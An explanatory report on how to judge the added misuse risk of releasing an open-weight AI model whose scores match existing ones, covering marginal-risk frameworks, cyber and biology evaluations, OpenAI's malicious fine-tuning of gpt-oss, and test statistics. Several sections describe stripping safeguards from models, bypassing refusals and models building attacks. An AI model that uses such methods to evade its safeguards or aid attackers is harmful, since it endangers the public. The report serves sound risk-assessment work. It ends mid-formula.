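# What a second comparable open-weight model adds, and which additions matter for misuse

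## Open weights, comparable models and added risk

A large AI model, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, is essentially a very long list of numbers. These numbers, called *weights* or parameters, determine how the model turns an input into an output, such as a question into an answer or a description into a picture. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights until the output improves. For the leading models, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed.

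Some developers keep a model's weights on their own machines and let customers send requests over the internet, while others publish the weights. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an *open-weight model*, so users benefit from the developer's spending but pay only for the hardware to run the model. People often call these models "open source", but that usually overstates how open they are, because most releases leave out the training data and training code, and some have licences that restrict use.

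New open-weight models appear often, and many score about as well as one that is already available. People often argue that such a model adds no risk, because anyone who wanted to misuse a model that capable already could. They are sometimes right. Judging when requires knowing the baseline against which added risk is measured, and how much two models with similar scores can still differ.

### Why nobody can recall a release

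The developer of a closed model can withdraw a version after releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted itself, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and it cannot roll back the copies people have downloaded. Downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, soon exceeded 3 million a month.

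Hosting sites can take a model down, which Clare and colleagues call a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but a determined person can still find another copy. The first *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues (2025), notes that even Llama-3.1-405B, among the largest open-weight models of its day, fits on a USB stick. Restrictions on who may download a model have also proved hard to enforce. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), cites the release of Meta's first LLaMA model in March 2023 as evidence.

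Developers of open-weight models lose control over more than distribution. If they find a flaw, they can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. They also can't see what people do with the model on their own machines, and users can remove the safeguards added in training. Because old releases stay in circulation, the stock of open-weight models only grows with each new release.

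### What "comparable" usually means

People who call two models comparable nearly always mean that their benchmark scores are similar. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks, and developers publish results on a dozen or more of them at launch. Clare and colleagues use the word this way when they report that R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025, matched OpenAI's closed model o1 on a number of benchmarks. The research institute Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single scale. Clare and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on that kind of measure.

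Two models have *headline parity* if they score similarly on the general benchmarks by which people usually rank models. The *earlier model* is the open-weight model already available, and the *second release* is the later one with similar scores.

Two models with the same average score across many tests may have different weaknesses. Clare and colleagues describe current capabilities as "jagged", meaning that a system may manage hard tasks and fail at ones that look easier. The headline score is also for one version of the model, usually the largest, running on hardware that most people don't own.

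A release can include more than the finished weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inventory drawn up at a 2024 workshop of open-source developers and researchers. Besides those weights, the inventory lists the base weights from before the later training, snapshots from partway through training, compressed weights, versions adapted to particular tasks, the code for running the model and training it further, the datasets, the documentation and the licence. Two releases can match on headline measures and still differ on every one of these.

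### Marginal risk and its six steps

*Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already pose. Kapoor and colleagues made the idea central to the debate in early 2024. They argued that people who warned about open models often showed that a model could do something harmful without checking whether a search engine could do it too. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported a broad consensus that the risks of openness should be judged by marginal risk.

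Kapoor and colleagues borrowed from threat modelling in computer security and set out six steps for analysing any one kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat. Name the misuse, the way someone would carry it out, and who that someone is, since a lone hacker and a state agency have different means.
2. Establish the existing risk in the absence of open models. Phishing emails and disinformation were around long before them.
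3. Establish the existing defences, again in the absence of open models: spam filters, for instance, or laws against distributing the material.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. An open model that repeats what Wikipedia says about a pathogen duplicates a risk. One that lets people make sexual images of a specific person from her photographs creates something new.
5. Ask how easily society can defend against the new risk, allowing for defences that don't exist yet and for the help that models may give to defenders.
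6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast the cost of running models will fall.

They then checked seven published studies of misuse against this list and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that these six studies were insufficient on their own to show an added risk, but that this did not make them wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had tools for the job and defenders had better access to their own systems. That judgement applied to the models of early 2024. Two years later, Clare and colleagues could cite AI agents that had found previously unknown flaws in software, so the fourth step would need to be redone. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made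 without the subject's consent, because open models increased the number of people who could make them. Photoshop had made such images possible for decades, but using it took skill. Once somebody had adapted an open image model to the purpose, non-experts could use it, and many of these models ran on an iPhone or a MacBook.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the steps give no way to weigh added risk against the benefits of a release and can't cover harms that nobody has thought of.

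Steps 2 and 3 raise a further difficulty for a second release. They take a world without open models as their baseline, whereas the claim that a second release adds nothing relies on a baseline that already contains the earlier model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these the pre-AI and post-AI baselines and finds that AI developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they mean. OpenAI, for example, compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that were already available, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) records. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that an increase in risk should be stated in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

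### The objection that small additions add up

Suppose, for illustration, that every new release is 5% riskier than the last, and every developer compares its model only with the last. After ten releases, total risk is about 63% higher than at the start, although no comparison has shown an increase of more than 5%. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" scenario, in which minor marginal risks accumulate until somebody releases an unacceptably dangerous technology without ever having taken a large step. Clare and colleagues repeat the objection a year later, arguing that increments can compound into a substantial increase in total risk even if each release looked acceptable when it came out.

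The 2025 report's remedy is for companies or regulators to set a stable level of tolerable risk first, then compare each marginal increase against it. In the made-up series, a regulator who had set the limit at 25% above the starting point would have allowed four releases and stopped the fifth. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries already test systems against acceptability criteria that they set beforehand, within a fixed baseline.

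*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects basing the decision to release an open model on a comparison with the previous open release, calling this "a slippery slope". A Transformer opinion piece, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, describes comparison with existing models as "a moving target", and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon followed with open-weight models of similar capability but without comparable evaluations. Each such release becomes part of the next developer's baseline, even if nobody tested it.

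*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that if developers may also count the models they expect from competitors when judging added risk, each can act recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that matching a rival's lower standards leaves total risk unchanged only under certain conditions. For example, accidents tend to increase with the number of users, whatever rivals do.

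Setting a fixed risk threshold is harder than recommending one. In November 2026 Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that nobody had yet articulated risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Their framework is of interest partly because Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced it with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. They also argue that the same capability can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on how well a society can absorb the harm. The tolerable level of capability could then change while the tolerable level of risk stayed fixed, because better screening of DNA orders or faster software patching would make room for releases that were previously too dangerous.

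Not everyone agrees that a limit should be set first. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* proposes permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only on reasonably confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. The disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof, which is hard to settle because, if risk grows in small steps, the evidence against any single step will always be weak. But a limit that nobody can measure models against will also stop harmless releases that have real benefits.

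Both camps can take it for granted that each comparable release adds only a little. Headline parity doesn't establish even that.

### Access and performance

A distinction from the economics of training helps here. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, studied what happens as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. In 2021 it cost $5. They write the performance $p$ that an investment $i$ buys as $p = f(i)$, and observe that progress lifts the whole curve, with two results:

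- A given level of performance now takes less money, so more people can reach it. This is the *access effect*, a shift of the curve to the left.
- A given amount of money now buys more performance, for everyone. This is the *performance effect*, a shift upwards.

Pilz and colleagues define both effects for the cost of training a model. They treat the publication of weights separately, as a way for others to avoid that cost entirely. Applying the two effects to the cost of *running* a model that someone else has trained is a small extension of their idea. If a graph plots the capability of the best model a person can run against the money they can spend on hardware, the curve again rises. A new release can raise the curve at some budgets and leave it unchanged at others.

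A headline score is a single point on this curve, usually at the far right, where the hardware budget is not a constraint. If the second release matches the first one's headline score, that point does not move. At smaller hardware budgets, the curve may still have moved a long way without changing the headline score, for instance because the second release includes a small version that is much better than any earlier model of its size.

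Few would-be misusers have the resources to make full use of the largest open-weight models. Tse and colleagues observe that serving and adapting these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. They sort actors into four tiers, which are ordinary users who don't modify the model, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of a model developer. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, separates six attributes that such tiers combine: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time. *Beyond Release* (2025) similarly distinguishes publishing a model from giving people access to it. Whether someone can use a model depends on resources, technical usability and how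 useful the model is for their purpose.

### A simple model of who gains what

All this suggests a simple rule. The model below is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Each actor uses the most capable model that their hardware, skill and money allow. A second release therefore adds risk only if it lets someone use a more capable model than they could before.

In symbols, let $s(m,a)$ be the score that actor $a$ can actually get out of model $m$, with zero for a model that $a$ cannot run. Before the second release the actor has

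$$C_a = \max_{m} s(m,a)$$

where the maximum runs over all models then available. Call the second release $n$. Afterwards the actor has $C'_a = \max(C_a,\, s(n,a))$. If $P(C)$ is the chance of succeeding at some harmful task with a model of score $C$, and everyone tries once, the release adds

$$\sum_a \left[P(C'_a) - P(C_a)\right]$$

expected successes. The sum can't be negative, since old models stay available and nobody has to switch to a worse one. It is zero if the second release gives no actor anything better than they already had. The argument that a comparable model adds no risk amounts to the claim that this sum is zero, and a matching headline score shows only that the terms for the best-equipped actors are.

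Suppose ten groups own a server, 200 own a workstation, and 5,000 own a gaming card, the graphics processor in a home computer built for video games. The best models they can run score 60, 45 and 30, and at those scores an attempt succeeds 10%, 4% and 1% of the time. Then a second release also scores 60 on a server, so journalists report no progress. But its small version scores 45 and fits in a gaming card's memory.

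| Groups | Best score before | Expected successes before | Best score after | Expected successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with a server | 60 | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| 200 with a workstation | 45 | 8 | 45 | 8 |
| 5,000 with a gaming card | 30 | 50 | 45 | 200 |
| Total | | 59 | | 209 |

Expected successes rise from 59 to 209, entirely because of the bottom row. A comparison of headline scores would have shown no increase.

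The result depends heavily on the task. If no model scoring below 60 can help with the harmful task, only the ten groups with servers have any chance of success. Their expected total is one success both before and after the second release, so the release adds nothing. If the task needs a score of 45, the expected total rises from 9 to 209, a far steeper relative rise than in the original example, because each gaming card owner goes from no chance to a 4% chance. If a model scoring 30 does the job as well as any other, the second release again adds nothing, because the 5,000 gaming card owners already had what they needed.

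Cheaper access matters most for harms that new small models can assist with but earlier small models could not. Sexual images made from photographs of real people are an example. The open image models of 2022 and 2023 made it possible to produce them on ordinary phones and laptops, and Bengio and colleagues cite several studies that found a large increase in such material as a result. For tasks that only the strongest models can assist with, a better small model changes little until small models become capable enough too, which according to Pilz and colleagues eventually happens.

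The harm a second release adds also depends on how much damage each extra success does. Suppose a different second release has no better small version but is stronger at this task, and raises the ten server groups' success rate from 10% to 20%. It adds one expected success, where the small version added 150. The 150 are worse if the task is a fraudulent email, but one extra success in an attack that could kill thousands of people would matter more than any number of emails. This rise in the success rate is the performance effect. Similar headline benchmark scores don't rule it out, because general benchmarks don't test the harmful task and nobody has yet adapted the new model to it.

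Researchers have begun to build models of this general kind using estimated rather than invented numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines attack scenarios by the level of the attacker, the target and the method, for example ransomware against a small company. It estimates the risk in each scenario with no significant use of AI and with every attacker making full use of it. The difference is the marginal risk of AI as a whole. To isolate the risk added by a second release, researchers would have to estimate the risk in the same scenarios with the earlier model available to attackers, and then with both models available. The result would depend on which models attackers at each level can run.

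### Where the model breaks down

The rule treats skill as something each actor either has or lacks, but in practice people can rely on other people's skill. Tse and colleagues think the interaction between their tiers matters more than any tier alone. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download and run directly. Such a *derivative*, a model made from another one, can be counted in the sum as one more release. But then the effect of the original release depends on what other people later make from it, which no one knows at launch.

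The example also fixes the number of actors at 5,000. If a harmful task becomes feasible on a home computer, some people who would never have bought a workstation for it will attempt it, and that number will grow. But the example also leaves out defenders, who get the better small model too and may use it to find and fix weaknesses first. Accounting for defenders is the fifth of Kapoor and colleagues' steps, and it could raise or lower the total.

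A more basic fault with taking the maximum is that people can use more than one model. If two models each succeed at a task 10% of the time and their failures are independent, someone who tries both has a 19% chance of success, although under the rule the second release adds nothing. The gain is much smaller when the models fail on the same problems, so it depends on how different they are, which equal scores don't measure. An actor can also split a task and give each part to whichever model does it better.

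The last problem is that the rule covers only the day of release, when the earlier model is available and people trust it. Its availability and people's trust in it can both change. A hosting site may take the model down, which leaves existing copies intact but deters people who don't yet have one. A commercial service that runs the model for people without the hardware may drop it or start to monitor its use. Researchers may find a backdoor in it, a planted behaviour that some trigger sets off, which gives even people with their own copies a reason to stop using it. If another developer has released an equally strong model, a misuser can switch to that one and lose little. A hospital or university that has built its systems on the earlier model benefits from having the same backup.

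## How developers test whether a model adds risk

Developers and governments also compare models on harmful tasks, or on harmless stand-ins for them, because general benchmarks can't show whether a second release adds risk. Zhang describes three main methods. In an automated test, the model completes exercises that software can grade. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model. In an uplift trial, researchers give people the same task with and without the model and measure the difference. Comparisons between open-weight models rely mostly on automated tests because testers can repeat them cheaply for each new model.

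### Equal general scores, unequal hacking scores

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), both government bodies, publish comparisons of this kind. Both tested two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which came out about two months apart in the first half of 2026. The scores below, in per cent, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The last column gives the scores of Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

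| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90.4 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97.1 | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 73.6 | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 43.8 | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking puzzles | 32 (estimate) | 39.3 | 65.6 |
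| ExploitBench | Turning a known flaw into a working attack | not tested | 21.4 | 57.2 |

CAISI used seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and software engineering, and the two open models differ by no more than 2.1 points on any of them. Based on those seven benchmarks, GLM-5.2 appears to add nothing as a second release.

The two models are further apart at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. AISI also tested both on a *cyber range*, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. The network has about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need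 roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, while V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model that was never among the best at hacking. AISI treats the range as weaker evidence than the short tasks because AISI has only a few ranges and because a model may stall from poor planning as well as poor hacking.

The same pattern is stronger for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview, which differ by 1.5 points on GPQA and 36 on ExploitBench. Part of the reason is that scores on GPQA and the mathematics tests are already close to the maximum. When every model scores above 90%, a test barely distinguishes between them, so similar scores are weak evidence of similar ability.

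A second pair of open models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3, came out in the summer of 2026. They tie at 60 on a general index, seven points above GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), while GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in Z.AI's own tests, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Scores from different testers aren't strictly comparable. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 21.4% in CAISI's report of early July and 24% in the joint assessment later that month. But the 22-point gap between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 is far larger than that difference, and by September CAISI, too, rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

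Even "hacking" is too broad a category for comparing models. By Z.AI's figures, GLM-5.3 slightly beat Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding and confirming software flaws, scoring 84.5% to 83.8% on the CyberGym benchmark, but trailed by 54.4% to 78.0% at turning flaws into working attacks. A comparison on CyberGym alone would miss that gap. Results can also be uneven within the skill of turning flaws into attacks, as Kimi K3's were. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed the whole 32-step range in one of ten attempts, which no open model they had previously tested had done. Yet in 41 ExploitBench tasks it never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the leading models managed in 20 on average.

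These comparisons give each model the same number of *tokens*, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes, but not the same amount of money. AISI estimated that a full run on the range costs about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro at the developers' list prices, so an attacker with $46 could run V4-Pro, the weaker model, 38 times. A test with a fixed token budget can't show whether 38 attempts with the weaker model beat one with the stronger model, which depends on the task.

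### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

All these scores describe models as their developers released them. A misuser can train an open-weight model further, so it is more relevant to compare what the models can do after that training. OpenAI tried to measure this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* observes that developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. A high refusal rate does little to stop a user who can remove the refusals.

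OpenAI's researchers tested gpt-oss by acting as the attacker. They made a version that almost never refused, then trained it further to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They called this *malicious fine-tuning*. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Few real attackers would match the training methods, which were the best OpenAI had in-house.

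OpenAI compared gpt-oss, after the extra training, with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with its closed model o3. For biology it used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, as a rough upper limit on what people could get from a closed model by bypassing its refusals. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the further-trained gpt-oss stayed below o3, it would presumably be below "High" as well.

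The biology tests were mostly harmless stand-ins, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure.

| Test | Task | Human expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple choice on know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
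| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failures in unpublished procedures | 80th percentile of 12 PhD biologists | Lower | Significantly higher than all three |

The extra training raised several of these scores considerably. The released model scores zero on the Gryphon test because it refuses, while the fine-tuned model beat the human experts. The fine-tuned model still did worse than the experts at finding errors in procedures, even though OpenAI had built training data for that task. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. Fine-tuned gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and about three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. SecureBio finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, so nobody ran those two models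 on these four tests.

To test cybersecurity risk, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles, but its improvement on a harder, professional set was within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The model failed mostly because it misjudged how long its tools would take or gave up on a promising approach too early, problems that have little to do with hacking.

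The researchers also estimated what persistence would buy. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice a model that fails once tends to fail again for the same reason, so they fitted

$$1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ captures how far repeated attempts resemble each other. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That is feasible for someone who searches open-source code for flaws on their own machine. It is much less so against a live system, where hundreds of failed attempts would attract attention.

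OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but wouldn't substantially advance what open-weight models could do. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored about the same as the released model did without a browser.

OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the three open rivals, an imbalance the paper acknowledges. Marginal risk depends on the gap between gpt-oss after malicious training and the best earlier model after the same training. If training would have improved the rivals too, the true gap is smaller than the one OpenAI measured. The test therefore tends to overstate the added risk, which is the safer error when deciding whether to release a model. Its estimate isn't a strict upper limit, because OpenAI used small training sets and simple software around the model, and a later attacker might improve on both.

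The comparison also can't show whether gpt-oss is easier to train for harm than its rivals, since nobody trained the rivals that way. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* acknowledges that it treats test scores as the only thing that affects marginal risk, and that models could also differ in how easy they are to fine-tune or run and in how often they make things up. OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes but studied mainly the larger. That is the right choice for assessing a rich attacker, but the smaller model runs on much cheaper hardware, so most of the access effect would come from it.

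### What METR's review changed

OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise the method before the release. One of them, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI wanted only suggestions that it could carry out in 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. o3 had beaten the human experts on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a later model's score on it might determine whether that model counted as "High". METR asked for checks on the test's reliability. An earlier version of the test turned out to overstate performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. METR also asked for training data that resembled the test more closely, and OpenAI added laboratory procedures containing deliberate mistakes. In response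 to other urgent requests, OpenAI specified which attacker it had in mind, reported refusals separately from failures of ability, and showed how results changed with more computing power.

OpenAI didn't fully meet the sixth request, which was for clear criteria on when to call a model "High". It told METR that it had written down thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it chose them. Outsiders therefore don't know what score would have stopped the release, though they can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests.

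OpenAI counts nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR counts eight and considers one more partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of the seven recommendations on getting better performance from the model, but only two of the six on running additional tests. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though it says its conclusions did not change.

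A footnote in METR's account describes a case that the review left out. A biology start-up with more money than OpenAI's imagined attacker could retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research, then publish the new weights. OpenAI's test doesn't cover how someone could misuse the retrained model.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

In July 2026 the American developer Thinking Machines released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was near the frontier, so the company mainly asked whether they would add to the risk from existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* goes further than the usual argument from comparable models, calling a finding that a model doesn't advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient". The company also considered whether *multimodality* (handling images and sound as well as text), customisability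 and accessibility might make harmful capability easier to use.

Thinking Machines staff evaluated both models for dangerous knowledge and skills, broader misuse, and handling of harmful requests in several media. Four outside organisations also probed Inkling before release. FAR.AI looked at weapons and hacking, while the others covered general misuse, vulnerable users, and scheming or sabotage by the model. Thinking Machines also trained versions that complied with harmful requests and ran them on the tests for weapons and cyber capabilities. In every case it found the models in line with existing open-weight models, and it concluded that release was "not likely to add material risk". The post gives no scores and doesn't name the comparison models, so outsiders can't check how similar the results were.

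To test multimodality, the company used harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. This measures whether the model can tell a harmful request from an innocent one, but not whether images make a harmful task easier. They might in laboratory work, where someone whose experiment has failed may find it much easier to send a photograph than to describe what went wrong. SecureBio's virology test originally used laboratory images, but OpenAI had to cut it to 101 text-only questions because gpt-oss can't process images. A second model that scored the same on those questions but could also read the images would be more useful to some people. Testing for this would mean running the image questions too, and comparing the result with what an earlier text-only model can do from a written description.

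For customisation, the versions of Inkling that no longer refused gave no new help with weapons or hacking, so removing the safeguards revealed no hidden capability. But the post doesn't describe training Inkling to get better in these fields, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It also doesn't compare how much effort the same improvement would take on Inkling and on an earlier model, so a model that people can adapt in an afternoon and one that takes a specialist team a month could both pass the test.

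Thinking Machines argues that neither model meaningfully broadens access because models at least as strong "are already downloadable", but it did not measure this. The relevant test for Inkling-Small is a comparison with the best earlier model that fits on the same hardware, including the cost of reaching a given score on a harmful task. Thinking Machines may well have had the data, since it evaluated the small model separately, which OpenAI largely did not. Its conclusion is sound if the comparison models were of similar size, but if they were much larger, a finding that Inkling-Small was "in line" with them would be evidence that it broadens access.

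### How small a gap a test can detect

Even if a developer tests both models on the harmful task, trains them equally hard, and finds almost the same score, the scores could still be too noisy to show that the models are equally good.

Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 make a convenient example. Z.AI had held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners examined the model, then released them under an MIT licence. At the end of September 2026 Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks on its own. They also got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and had itself kept Mythos Preview from general release. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the count of successes: GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of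 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. (By early October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.)

The success rates are 12.2% and 13.7%, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. If someone repeated the test, chance alone would change both counts. The usual measure of how much is the standard error of the difference,

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

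where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates and $n$ is the number of attempts with each model. Here it comes to about 2.3 points, so the gap is well within what chance would produce between two equally good models. A 95% confidence interval runs about two standard errors either way. On this evidence GLM-5.3 could be anything from 6 points worse than Mythos Preview to 3 points better.

This result doesn't show that the two models are equal, because the test can't rule out a deficit of six points, nearly half of Mythos Preview's 13.7% success rate. To detect a true gap of 1.5 points four times out of five, the usual convention for reliability, a tester would need more than 8,000 attempts with each model.

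The formula also assumes that every attempt is independent. If the 410 attempts were ten tries at each of 41 tasks, and a model either always or never solved a given task, the test would contain only 41 independent observations, and the standard error would be about 7.4 points. Real tests fall between full independence and this extreme. Giving both models the same tasks helps, because a tester can then compare them task by task and differences in difficulty partly cancel out.

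Anthropic's second test had 100 tasks. GLM-5.3 succeeded at four, Mythos Preview at six and GLM-5.2 at none. The gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3, so this test is even weaker evidence than the first of which is better. This test alone also isn't enough to be confident that GLM-5.3 is better than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. A model that succeeds 3% of the time would still fail all of 100 independent tasks about 5% of the time. And if the two GLM models were equally good and had four successes between them, GLM-5.3 would get all four about 6% of the time.

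日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the firm's best result so far for an openly available model. Thirteen scenarios are very few, and counting any attack completed at least once is generous because more attempts can only raise the number. That count is appropriate for an attacker who can keep trying, but not for one who gets a single chance. Agreement between testers who used different tasks is more persuasive than any one of these results.

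Running more attempts reduces chance error but not errors in the set-up. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.AI recommends. That drop is larger than any gap between GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro on the general benchmarks. A tester who used the recommended prompt for only one model could create or hide a difference, and the reported margin of error would not reflect this.

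Noise is especially awkward for a developer who hopes to show that a release adds no risk, because a small test will usually find no significant difference simply because it is small. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer can partly address this by deciding beforehand how large an increase would matter, then running enough attempts to rule out an increase of that size. Medical researchers do this to show that a cheap drug is no worse than an expensive one. This method keeps people from being reassured by a weak test, but it proves nothing about tasks that nobody tested.

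An increase of a few percentage points can matter. In the invented example of the gaming card owners, the added risk came from a rise in the success rate from 1% to 4%. On 100 tasks, the expected number of successes would rise from one to four, and chance produces a difference that large quite often. Telling the two rates apart reliably would take more than 400 tasks for each model, several times as many as CAISI's 41 on ExploitBench or AISI's 70 short tasks.

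## A stronger base for fine-tuning

Two open-weight models that score the same when they come out may end up far apart after further training.

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a passage but doesn't reliably follow instructions. In *post-training*, the developer turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. Much of post-training is now *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. In *fine-tuning*, someone else uses the same methods to adapt a released model for their own purpose.

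### Equal scores, unequal potential

RL mostly strengthens what a model already does now and then. One model may fail a problem because it makes a mistake near the end, and another because it can't make a start. Both score zero, but the first will occasionally get the problem right, which gives training something to reward.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the starting snapshot affects the results of RL on OLMo, a family of models whose developer publishes snapshots from partway through training. Two snapshots each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same RL, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%. A snapshot from the end of the text-prediction stage started lower, at 2.5%, and gained 79.5 points on average.

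Mao and colleagues call this potential *reachability* and define it as

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta)=\sup_{A}\ \mathbb{E}\left[J(A_B(\theta))\right]$$

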